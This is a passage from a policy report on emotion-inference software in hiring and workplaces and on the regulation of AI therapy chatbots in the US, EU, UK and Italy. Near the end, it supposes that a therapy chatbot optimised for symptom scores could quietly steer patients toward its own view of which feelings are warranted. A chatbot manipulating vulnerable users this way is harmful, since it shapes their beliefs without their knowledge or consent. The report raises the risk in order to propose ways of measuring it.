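| Voice | Probably applies | Matter only if the ban does not apply |
| Typing rhythm | Probably applies | Matter only if the ban does not apply |
| Written words | Does not apply, on the Commission's reading | Apply from December 2027 |

The GDPR already applies, and it treats emotion labels drawn from voice and from text almost alike. As Horiuchi explains, both can count as personal data, and producing them can count as profiling, so an employer who labels applicants this way must tell them about the processing and limit its purpose. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data that reveals someone's health, even indirectly. The label "emotionally unstable" might qualify if the employer takes it as a sign of mental illness, but the GDPR has no general category for inferences about the mind.

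Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer can't avoid this restriction by having someone in human resources approve every rejection without looking. Under guidance endorsed by the EDPB, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. If a recruiter reads the answers, considers the label and then rejects the applicant, Article 22 probably does not apply, even if the label strongly influenced the recruiter.

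### Scoring what workers say

Employers already use such software on existing staff, and call centres use it heavily. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in UK call centres in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording. This typically included sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a conversation is. Union representatives told the researchers that these scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%.

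Some workers saw their scores fall after the software arrived and could not find out why. Managers and developers typically assured them that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Representatives from eight call centres doubted this, and many suspected that the software penalised certain accents or disadvantaged neurodiverse staff. The researchers found less hostility to the software in call centres that let workers ask a manager to review a bad score.

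The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the dispute shows how hard the EU's distinction may be to enforce. An agent sees the same number whether the software scores words or tone. A manager who barely understands the software may not know which it scores, so a regulator would have to inspect the product.

Burger King is testing a headset assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) confirms that Patty can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share this with managers. The company calls it a coaching tool and denies that it scores individuals. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reports that the words can contribute to a "friendliness" assessment for a whole restaurant.

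The software can count polite words without inferring any feeling. An employee can say "thank you" to a customer they despise, and Patty will count it. In Hochschild's terms, the company has a rule about what staff should show, and the software measures whether they follow it. An EU restaurant could probably count polite words this way without breaching the ban, but that would become doubtful if the software also analysed how friendly employees sounded, since the Commission says that companies can't avoid the ban by describing emotions as attitudes. Burger King may be planning such analysis, as Privacy Guides' *Burger King is Rolling Out AI in Employees’ Headsets* (2026) reports that the company also wants to capture the tone of conversations.

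Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the British firm Co-op Legal Services uses an OpenAI-powered system to give staff pass-or-fail marks on more than 50 aspects of each call. Some of the callers are recently bereaved. The firm says it uses the marks to support and coach staff, and that it wants to offer every client "empathy and understanding". If any of the marks measures empathy, the software is judging how staff express emotion on difficult calls.

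### How much written words reveal

Even if the law treated voice and text alike, the employer would still need a reason to believe the label. Horiuchi cites a 2024 study in which Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's "Big Five" personality traits from up to 200 of each person's old Facebook posts. One of these traits, neuroticism, is close to emotional instability. The estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at .29 on average, ranging from .22 to .33 across the traits.

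A correlation of .29 is better than guessing but of little use for deciding whom to reject. Suppose an employer rejects the 10% of applicants with the highest instability scores. If both the scores and the questionnaire answers follow a bell curve, only about 21% of those rejected would also be in the most unstable 10% according to their own answers, compared with 10% by chance. If the correlation rose to .6, the figure would be about 39%, so the employer would still be wrong about six in ten of the people rejected.

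Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. El-Tawil and colleagues found closer agreement with speakers' own reports, but those reports covered how positive or negative the speakers felt at the time, which is easier to find in a person's words than a lasting trait. Job applicants also write to impress, so a model that performs well on Facebook posts or candid monologues could do much worse on their answers to an employer.

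Inoshita argues that better models would not entirely solve the problem, because some disagreement about which emotion a passage expresses will always remain. Inoshita concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say over what it means, a principle called "affective sovereignty". This works well for feelings such as grief or anger, but it is less convincing for the label "emotionally unstable", because an applicant has an obvious reason to deny it and former colleagues might be better judges. Even so, the principle would give the applicant a valuable right to see the label and answer it before the employer decides.

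### Horiuchi's proposal

Horiuchi proposes a single test for all such labels, whatever data they come from. The proposal responds to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2025. UNESCO asks governments to apply the same ethical principles to neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, and to consider treating both as sensitive personal data. It also recommends tiers of regulation based on risk. The Recommendation isn't binding, and it does not specify the number of tiers or what should trigger them. Horiuchi tries to fill in those details.

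The trigger has three parts, and all must be present:

- Technology produces or materially shapes a score, label, ranking or other representation, or someone has set it up to do so.
- Someone presents or uses the result as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is psychologically disposed.
- The result is linked, or could reasonably be linked, to an identifiable person.

The trigger applies even if a vendor calls the result "engagement" or "risk", the label is inaccurate, or nobody has been harmed. It excludes ordinary word prediction, recommendations based only on a person's choices, and human judgements made without software.

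Once the trigger applies, duties can arise when a company collects the data, when it produces the label and when somebody uses the label. Following the rules later does not repair an earlier breach, so an applicant's consent to the use of a label would not excuse collecting the data secretly. Companies must also record how they obtained the label, including what task they set and how far the person cooperated. An employer could then see that a vendor had tested its software only on Facebook posts.

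Seven questions determine how strict the duties are:

1. Does the trigger apply?
2. Does the system use its inferences to alter treatment, communication or an important choice, without the person's consent or an independent human decision?
3. Is the collection, inference or use hidden from the person?
4. Does the label feed into a major decision, such as one about a job, insurance or health care?
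5. Would refusal cost the person a great deal, because the organisation controls something important and offers no equivalent alternative?
6. Is there a heightened risk, such as an invasive sensor, continuous monitoring or a person who is vulnerable because of age, health or dependence on an institution?
7. Could the system make a serious error in intervening that would be hard to reverse?

The answers determine whether a practice falls into one of three tiers or a separate category of presumptive prohibition. Placement in that category depends partly on whether the label concerns a "core attribute", which includes mental health, political or religious commitment, and personality traits that are highly sensitive or reveal a vulnerability.

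| Result | When it applies | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Presumptive prohibition | Yes to question 2; or yes to 3 or 5, where the label concerns a core attribute and feeds a major decision or personalised manipulation | The practice may not go ahead without a narrow legal exception |
| Tier 3 | Otherwise, yes to 4, 5 or 7 | Validation for the actual use, independent review, and a way to contest the result |
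| Tier 2 | Otherwise, yes to 6 | Testing across groups and contexts, explicit permission, and limits on storage and reuse |
| Tier 1 | Everything else the trigger covers | Notice, a plain account of uncertainty, deletion, and no transfer to others by default |

Both versions of the hiring case meet the trigger and involve a major decision about a job. Horiuchi puts the equivalent pair of brain signals and text in Tier 3. The employer would have to validate the software for hiring, disclose the label's role in the decision, and give a human reviewer authority to disregard the label. Where feasible, it would also have to offer applicants an equivalent route that doesn't use the software.

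In ordinary hiring, though, the result could be much stricter. "Emotionally unstable" is plausibly a core attribute, because it reveals a vulnerability and may suggest mental illness. If the employer does not tell applicants about the software, the practice is presumptively prohibited. The same is true if the employer tells applicants but rejects those who refuse, provided that the job is important to them and they have no equivalent alternative. Tier 3 therefore applies only if the employer is open about the software and gives applicants a real choice. This analysis is the same whatever the source of the label.

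The call-centre scores would also meet the trigger if managers treated them as evidence of how an agent felt, and nobody would first have to establish whether the software used words or tone. Burger King's restaurant-wide assessment might not, because it does not name a person. But if only one employee was taking orders during a shift, a manager could easily work out whose friendliness the software had measured.

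### Objections to a single test

The proposal's trigger may cover too much. Horiuchi worries most that institutions will take weak inferences more seriously once the law has a name for them. The proposal therefore states that being covered does not make a label valid or admissible, and that an employer must not use a label it cannot justify.

That answers the worry about false authority well, but it does not help the manager whose chatbot described an employee as frustrated about the rota. The chatbot has made a statement about how an identifiable person feels, and the manager may act on it. The case would fall in at least Tier 1, and perhaps in Tier 2 because the employee depends on the employer. Explicit permission and formal testing make little sense for an email summary. The proposal would need an exception for such incidental remarks, and vendors would then try to fit their products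 into it.

Horiuchi accepts that the thresholds are also untested. Terms such as "substantial disadvantage" and "core attribute" require judgement, and companies would often make the first judgement about their own products. In the hiring case, whether the practice is permitted or prohibited depends on one disputed answer about how much an applicant loses by refusing. Horiuchi responds that a country without competent reviewers should not allow the riskier practices merely because it has a list of questions. This is sensible, but the proposal still depends on regulators having enough staff to check the answers.

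Defenders of special rules for brain data object that a common test would weaken protection where the intrusion is greatest. California, for example, counts neural data as sensitive but does not include information inferred from other sources in that category. Horiuchi would keep extra duties for brain data when the method warrants them. An employer that used an invasive sensor would have to show that the sensor was necessary, safe and removable. Using an ordinary headband would add no duties merely because it measured brain activity.

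A milder form of the objection applies to voices, because an applicant can rewrite a paragraph before sending it but can't easily stop their voice from shaking. This is a fair reason to protect people more against voice analysis, and it partly supports the EU's distinction. But it doesn't justify protecting an applicant much less when the employer makes the same decision from their writing.

The alternative Horiuchi takes most seriously is to regulate only what organisations do. Legislators could forbid employers to reject applicants because software has inferred that they are unstable, whatever data the software used. This would be simpler for hiring than the seven questions and three tiers, and Horiuchi agrees that such rules should take priority wherever legislators can define the harmful act directly. But bans like this would do less about labels that circulate before anyone acts on them.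 If the vendor kept the applicant's label and offered it to other employers, Horiuchi's rules would let the applicant see and challenge it before applying for another job.

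## Digital therapeutics and the line between treatment and wellness

Suppose two American companies license the same language model and give it nearly the same instructions. Each chatbot asks about the user's week and suggests exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts behind their moods. One company advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression, while the other promises only to help people feel better. A user could type the same complaint into both and get the same reply, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would expect clinical evidence for the first chatbot and might never look at the second.

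US law defines a medical device largely by its purpose. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing paper for a panel of outside advisers, explains that the agency establishes this purpose from the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of intent can come from the company's statements, the product's design or how the company distributes it.

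A company can't rely entirely on a "feel better" slogan to keep its chatbot from being regulated as a treatment. If the chatbot gave every new user a standard depression questionnaire and chose exercises according to the score, the FDA could argue that the company intended it to treat depression. But advertising claims are easier to prove than intentions inferred from a product's design, so careful wording still gives the company considerable protection.

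### What counts as wellness

Congress has excluded software from the definition of a device if it is intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January to replace a 2019 version, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Claims about stress, relaxation, sleep and self-esteem count as wellness claims. A product may even mention a chronic condition if it promotes healthy habits generally accepted to help people live with that condition.

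Some products fall between wellness software and fully regulated devices, and the FDA applies "enforcement discretion" to them. It accepts that they may be devices but does not intend to enforce the rules because the risk is low.

| Claim or function | FDA's treatment |
|---|---|
| Plays music to help users relax and manage stress | Not a device |
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help users live well with anxiety | General wellness |
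| Offers a daily coping skill to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition | Enforcement discretion |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Outside the wellness policy |
| Treats major depression through conversation | Device that needs FDA review |

The FDA's wellness policy covers only low-risk products. A product does not qualify if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as lasers or radiation, that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. None of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot. The guidance also recommends checking whether the FDA already regulates products of the same type. The agency already regulates computerised behavioural therapy, which counts against treating a chatbot meant to help people feel better as low-risk.

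But the low-risk test comes from FDA policy, and Congress's exclusion for wellness software contains no such test. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) points out that the statute itself excludes this software, whereas other wellness products depend on the agency's discretion. If the feel-better chatbot is unrelated to any disease, the FDA has no device authority over it, however bad its advice. To regulate it as a device, the agency would have to show that its purpose was medical.

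Covington also finds some ambiguities in the new text, and one passage could affect chatbots. In a discussion mainly about sensors, the guidance excludes products from wellness status if their interface or functions refer to specific diseases. If the FDA applied this to conversation, a chatbot that told a user "this sounds like depression" might count as a device. A cautious company would then train its chatbot never to use the word, even with a user who needed to hear it. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) describes the January changes as more flexible in places but not a wholesale revision.

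### Rejoyn and Woebot

A company that claims its product treats a condition usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. If the device is low to moderate risk, the company can show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the 510(k) route) or ask the FDA to classify it as a new type of device (the De Novo route). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires an independent demonstration that they are safe and effective. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that did not use AI, most of them available only on prescription.

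In March 2024, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, an app from Otsuka and Click Therapeutics that doctors can prescribe to adults aged 22 or over who already take an antidepressant for major depression. In its main exercise, users identify the emotions on a series of faces and try to remember whether each one matches a face they saw earlier. The app also includes short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy, but it is not a chatbot. The faces show the sort of stock expressions that Barrett and colleagues criticised, but the app uses them as a mental exercise and does not infer anyone's emotion from them.

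Otsuka and Click tested Rejoyn in Mirai, a randomised trial of 386 adults whose depression had not responded well enough to medication. Everyone kept taking their antidepressant and used either Rejoyn or a sham app that resembled it but lacked the active treatment. After six weeks, scores on a 60-point depression scale had fallen by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 with the sham. The difference of 1.78 points narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.057). In an analysis of everyone randomised, the difference was 2.12 points, which was significant.

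The sham group had about 80% of the improvement seen with the real app. The FDA notes that people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the choice of comparator matters, and a good sham should match the product in everything except the therapeutic element. Mirai suggests a small benefit at most, though that can justify clearing a product whose risks are also small.

Click has since gained clearance for Motivista, an app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, which include low motivation and reduced emotional expression. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) describes it as an addition to outpatient care managed by a clinician. Like Rejoyn, it does not hold open-ended conversations.

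The psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot in 2017 as a chatbot that guided people through CBT exercises, using replies its staff had written in advance. About 1.5 million people used it. The company offered it to consumers as a wellness product while seeking FDA authorisation for medical versions, including one for postpartum depression. It shut down the app on 30 June 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that AI was advancing faster than the agency could work out how to regulate it.

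A founder has an incentive to blame the regulator, and Woebot also faced new competition from chatbots that talked much more freely. The outcome is still uncomfortable, because Woebot scripted its replies, sought review and closed its app, while companies that made no medical claim could offer people in distress a chatbot that might say almost anything.

### What the Therabot trial tested

Therabot, developed by researchers at Dartmouth College, generates its own replies. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson told the advisers that the developers first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but these models gave unsafe or ineffective responses. The developers then had experts write example conversations based on CBT and trained Therabot on those.

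Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 questionnaire fell by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot, and the advantage remained at eight weeks.

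The difference in depression scores was large, about 0.85 standard deviations. But people on a waiting list know they are not getting help, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of attention, hope or pleasant conversation. Comparison with a sham chatbot that offered friendly conversation but no therapy would have been a harder test and, judging by Mirai, would probably have shown a smaller difference.

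Staff also supervised Therabot closely, reading every message, stepping in 15 times over participants' safety and correcting 13 inappropriate replies. These numbers are small for thousands of messages, but a company selling the chatbot to a million people would have to hire a great many readers or replace them with software. The trial shows that a carefully built chatbot can help people for a month or two under supervision, but it is much weaker evidence of how the same chatbot would perform unsupervised for a year.

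### The November 2025 meeting

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about such products on 6 November 2025. The chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available generative AI tools. According to the FDA's minutes, the meeting would cover only devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions. Several speakers then described how many people already used the excluded tools for support.

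The FDA based its questions on a hypothetical patient with major depression who is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. In the scenario, a doctor prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, for the patient to use alone at home. The FDA then changed this hypothetical product step by step.

| Version of the chatbot | Committee's view |
|---|---|
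| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but carries substantial risks |
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Much riskier, because current AI can't reliably do the diagnostic work |
| Over the counter, for several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest version for adults |
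| For people aged 21 or under | Needs large paediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians |

The version for sadness comes closest to judging emotion. Its user has no diagnosis and has simply "been feeling sad". Before treating that person, the chatbot must decide whether the sadness is a symptom or a fitting response to, say, a divorce. A human clinician makes the same judgement but can examine the patient, rule out physical causes and ask a relative. The committee objected on the grounds of missed illnesses and suicide risk, but a chatbot could also treat ordinary grief as a disorder.

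Before a product went on sale, the committee wanted trials that compared it with something stronger than a waiting list and excluded fewer patients. It also wanted outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning and how often the product misses a safety problem. Testing would begin under clinicians' supervision. After the product went on sale, the committee wanted its maker to monitor changes in performance, excessive use, harmful events and gradual spread into untested uses. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also lists a single-tap button for reaching further help, and labels that warn against overuse and state that the system is not a human therapist.

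The advisers could not settle where wellness ends and treatment begins. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the meeting that existing rules deal with the main risks and that such products can stay low-risk. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied, in effect, that the categories overlap, since a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Hull relies on repeated notices that Ash cannot diagnose and should be used alongside professional care. Those notices may be honest, but Zuckerman doubts that people who avoid therapy will heed them. Her objection is stronger, because a user's condition can worsen without any change in the company's claims.

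In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper covering all of medicine, and accepted comments until 19 October. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) reports that the FDA would base its requirements on how much a device does on its own and how serious the consequences could be. The agency would also test competence somewhat as medical training does, first with benchmarks and then in clinical conditions. The paper is not even draft guidance. In November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments and had not yet developed its policy.

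### On the market without authorisation

*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 authorisations in September 2026, none of them for a generative AI product for a mental health condition. No such authorisation is known to have followed by early December. The FDA also stated in its briefing paper that no AI-enabled device of any kind was authorised for mental health. That is doubtful, because *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (Moen, 2026) counts six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the agency's list, and the briefing paper treats autism as a mental illness.

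The FDA has cleared UpDoc, a device that uses a language model to talk to people with diabetes and help them adjust their insulin. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose while the model handles the conversation. A company can't separate the treatment from the conversation this way in talking therapy, because the conversation is the treatment.

Even so, Americans can now receive therapy from a generative AI system with the FDA's knowledge. Limbic, a London company, offers Unpacked to people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* describes scheduled phone calls in which a voice agent delivers 20 minutes of CBT with clinician oversight. Limbic is part of the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which MedTech Dive reports exempts selected companies from premarket authorisation while they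 collect data on real patients. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) notes that companies may charge for devices still under investigation, and that the exemption may be temporary.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, infers in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) that the agency found enough clinical evidence to let Unpacked on to the market. But according to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices are effective for these uses, so letting Unpacked on to the market does not amount to proof of benefit.

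The best public evidence comes from a study by Limbic in *Nature Medicine*, which Innolitics summarises. The researchers gave 227 volunteers a single live session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's system of checks. Clinicians then rated the transcripts for skill in CBT without knowing which was which. Limbic's version averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model, and it also outscored the human therapists. This is good evidence that the system can conduct a competent session, but it does not show that patients recover, and the study excluded volunteers who reported being at risk of harming themselves.

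Limbic's checks include software that infers 16 cognitive, behavioural and emotional states from what the patient says, and a model that flags messages suggesting suicide or abuse. The flagging model scored 0.69 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. If the two errors were equally common, it would miss 31 of every 100 messages it should flag. Limbic reduces the risk by excluding patients with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, and its clinicians receive alerts and review the sessions.

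### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

American states license therapists, so they can regulate AI therapy without deciding whether the software is a medical device. Illinois did so in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

The Illinois Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" could cover a chatbot sold as a way to feel better, which would escape FDA regulation. But the Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and the company would call its chatbot self-help material. Illinois could answer that the chatbot, unlike a workbook, responds to what a person tells it, although the outcome would probably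 still depend on how the company described the product.

Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and for supporting tasks such as preparing notes, as long as they remain responsible. The client must consent in writing before a session is recorded or transcribed for such a task. Professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce treatment plans without review. They also may not let it "detect emotions or mental states".

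The Illinois rule on detecting emotions is broader than the EU's ban in one respect. It is not limited to biometric data, so it would cover software that detects hopelessness in a client's typed messages. It is much narrower in another respect, because it binds only licensed professionals. A wellness app with no therapist involved may infer its users' emotions without breaching this provision. The rule also has no exception for incidental remarks, so a note-taking tool that wrote "client seemed anxious" could put a careful therapist in breach.

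Limbic's Unpacked would be hard to offer in Illinois because its voice agent delivers therapy directly to patients and its software infers their emotional states. The Act forbids licensed clinicians to delegate either task, so having them supervise the product does not help. State rules on practising therapy still apply despite the FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules.

Nevada and Utah also passed laws in 2025, and the three states differ mainly in how far they trust the software.

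| State | AI therapy offered to the public | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Prohibited unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Prohibited if the AI is specifically programmed to do a mental health professional's work | $15,000 |
| Utah | Permitted, with duties on disclosure, data and advertising | $2,500 |

Nevada also forbids companies to state or imply that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Because the law focuses on what an AI is specifically programmed to do, it leaves room for general-purpose chatbots that people happen to use for support. Utah's law covers generative chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, so coverage depends on the impression a product gives as well as its maker's claims. These chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their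 makers may not sell users' health information or what users type, with limited exceptions. A company can gain a legal defence by filing a safety policy with the state and following it.

Utah has continued to allow experiments. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reports plans for a pilot in which AI would renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients. Rhode Island, by contrast, followed Illinois in banning AI-provided therapy in June 2026, according to Steptoe. A month earlier, Pennsylvania had sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. A state can bring such a case under older licensing law, but this works better against a chatbot that claims a qualification than against one that gives the same advice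 in the role of a friend.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law draws the line between treatment and wellness in much the same place as US law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a product's status depends on the purpose its maker states in labels, instructions and advertising, and software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. A company that claims only that its software helps people feel better could therefore avoid that assessment in the EU with roughly the same wording that works in the US.

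In the EU, an AI wellbeing coach that reads emotions from employees' voices is exempt from the AI Act's workplace ban only if it is a medical device. Its maker therefore can't call it a wellness product to avoid medical device law and also call it therapy to keep selling it to employers.

The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025. Under the guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and how complex its functions are. A Limbic chatbot that helps assess people seeking talking therapy from the National Health Service had already obtained Class IIa certification in the UK in 2023. AI mental health products can therefore be certified, at least when they do preparatory work for a human therapist.

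### Scarce care and untested treatment

The shortage of therapists is the best argument for allowing AI therapy before the evidence is complete. The FDA says 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness and notes that many do not get consistent treatment. Therabot did better than a waiting list, which is a realistic comparison for a person with no prospect of seeing a therapist. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the advisory committee that digital tools help most when people are receiving no other care.

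The argument is weaker for people who could get care but choose the chatbot because it is easier, and for people with severe depression, who may die if a warning sign is missed. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots* reports that the panel hesitated to recommend the prescription chatbot for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight. Some members worried about a lasting division in which only richer patients get care from people and poorer ones are left with software. An insurer that had paid for a chatbot would have less reason to pay for more therapists.

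Strict rules for treatment products, however, still leave untested wellness products on the market. If the FDA demands a long trial for the chatbot that claims to treat depression and ignores the one that claims only to help people feel better, investors will prefer the second. Jacobson warned the committee against rigid rules that tie each product to one diagnosis or require a prescription, partly because so many people already use unregulated models. A pilot such as TEMPO is a reasonable compromise for supervised, lower-risk patients, provided that the FDA publishes the results and withdraws products that fail. It does not cover the wellness market, where nobody has to collect results.

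### What a symptom score would miss

Even a well-run trial of the depression chatbot might not detect a change in what its users think they ought to feel. The PHQ-9 measures how often, over the past two weeks, people have had problems such as low mood, poor sleep, tiredness or thoughts of self-harm, but not whether they consider their feelings justified.

The worker in the earlier example, whose manager cancelled a week of leave, might be depressed and start using a therapy chatbot. Over two months, one version of the chatbot might persuade the worker that anger at a manager is usually an overreaction, so the worker stops brooding and sleeps better. Another version might persuade the worker that the anger was right and that other people are at fault, so the worker stops feeling like a failure and also sleeps better. The worker's PHQ-9 score could fall by six points with either version, and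 both would look equally successful in a trial, even though they would have taught the worker opposite emotional norms.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) deliberately changes patients' judgements about which emotions are warranted. A therapist may rightly help a patient see that constant guilt is out of proportion, for example. An endpoint that treated every change in emotional norms as harm would therefore count good therapy as a failure. A better endpoint would have to distinguish patients who have examined a belief from those who have absorbed the chatbot's view, which is difficult.

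Some of the committee's suggestions would help a little. Measures of daily functioning might identify a worker who had quarrelled with everyone at the office, but would probably miss one who had learned to accept unfair treatment quietly. Expert ratings like those in Limbic's study could show whether a chatbot asks open questions or pushes a conclusion. But those ratings covered single sessions, and a slight push repeated over fifty sessions may look harmless in any one of them.

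Limbic's system also includes a model that predicts whether a reply will improve symptoms more than average. If a company selected replies using such predictions, its chatbot could come to express whichever view of a patient's feelings lowers symptom scores fastest, even though no one chose that view.

A trial could measure the change directly. Before and after treatment, researchers could describe everyday situations, such as a cancelled holiday or a friend's forgotten birthday, and ask participants how much anger or hurt would be reasonable in each. They could compare people who used the chatbot with people who used a sham and people who saw human therapists. If the chatbot users' answers became more alike but those of the therapists' patients did not, that would suggest the software was spreading a norm of its own. The FDA could ask for such a measure in a trial of the depression chatbot,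 but the feel-better company would not have to run a trial.

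## Replika and the Italian data protection authority

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched the companion chatbot Replika in 2017, according to Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023). Users design an avatar, choose whether it is a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and talk to it by text or voice. In early 2023 Luka promised that Replika could improve users' mood, calm their anxiety and help them find love. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* lists sexting among the features of Replika's paid subscription.

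Most of these promises are wellness claims, which tend to keep a product out of medical-device law. Italy's data protection authority was the first regulator to stop Replika, acting after journalists tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Its urgent order, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), describes a sign-up process that asked only for a name, an email address and gender. The app did not block users even when they said they were under age, and the chatbot kept giving them unsuitable replies. The authority added that features meant to act on a person's mood could increase the risks to vulnerable people.

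The order required Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so Luka had to block Replika there.

### The end of erotic role-play

In the same month, users in other countries lost access to erotic role-play with their companions. Luka soon restored the feature for some of them. By the end of March, it had told the authority that sexual conversation was available only to people who had been active users on 1 February 2023. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) attributes the removal to regulatory pressure. But the Italian order applied only in Italy and did not require Luka to remove sexual content for adults.

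The removal was a natural experiment, because a single decision by Luka changed how many companions behaved while their users' lives stayed much the same. Users were angry, partly because Luka had promoted the app with sexually suggestive advertising, as Museum of Failure's *Replika AI COMPANION* points out. Many also described grief. A companion now refused a user who had flirted with it for a year, which amounted to judging that the feelings it had encouraged the day before were unacceptable.

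Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied users' reactions in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They measured whether users thought their companion was still the same individual, whether they mourned it, and how they valued the new version. Users who felt that its identity had changed were more likely to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one, and the researchers' experiments supported the idea that the perceived change led to these reactions. The study is good evidence that some users were deeply attached, but it can't show how many grieved, since people who discuss a companion online or join a study about it are probably among the most attached.

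A regulator that forces a sudden change on a companion may therefore hurt some of the people it wants to protect. Advance notice or a gradual change might reduce that harm. The GDPR lets European users ask for a copy of their data, but it doesn't entitle them to keep a companion's personality.

### The fine and the appeal

In June 2023 the authority suspended its order on several conditions. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy, add an age check, make it easy to exercise data rights, and let users report inappropriate replies. It also had to stop children who failed the age check from immediately trying again with a different date of birth. For Italy, Luka proposed a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content, and the payment card would be a further check on age.

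The authority opened formal proceedings in February 2024, and Luka did not reply to the charges. The final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), assesses Replika as it stood on 2 February 2023 and finds breaches in three areas.

Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of personal data. In its privacy policy, it said only that it used data when the service required it, when users had consented, or when the law otherwise allowed it, and it gave no basis for using data to develop the language model. Luka later produced an impact assessment that relied on its legitimate interests as the basis for this development, but the assessment was undated, so it could not prove that Luka had identified that basis before the order.

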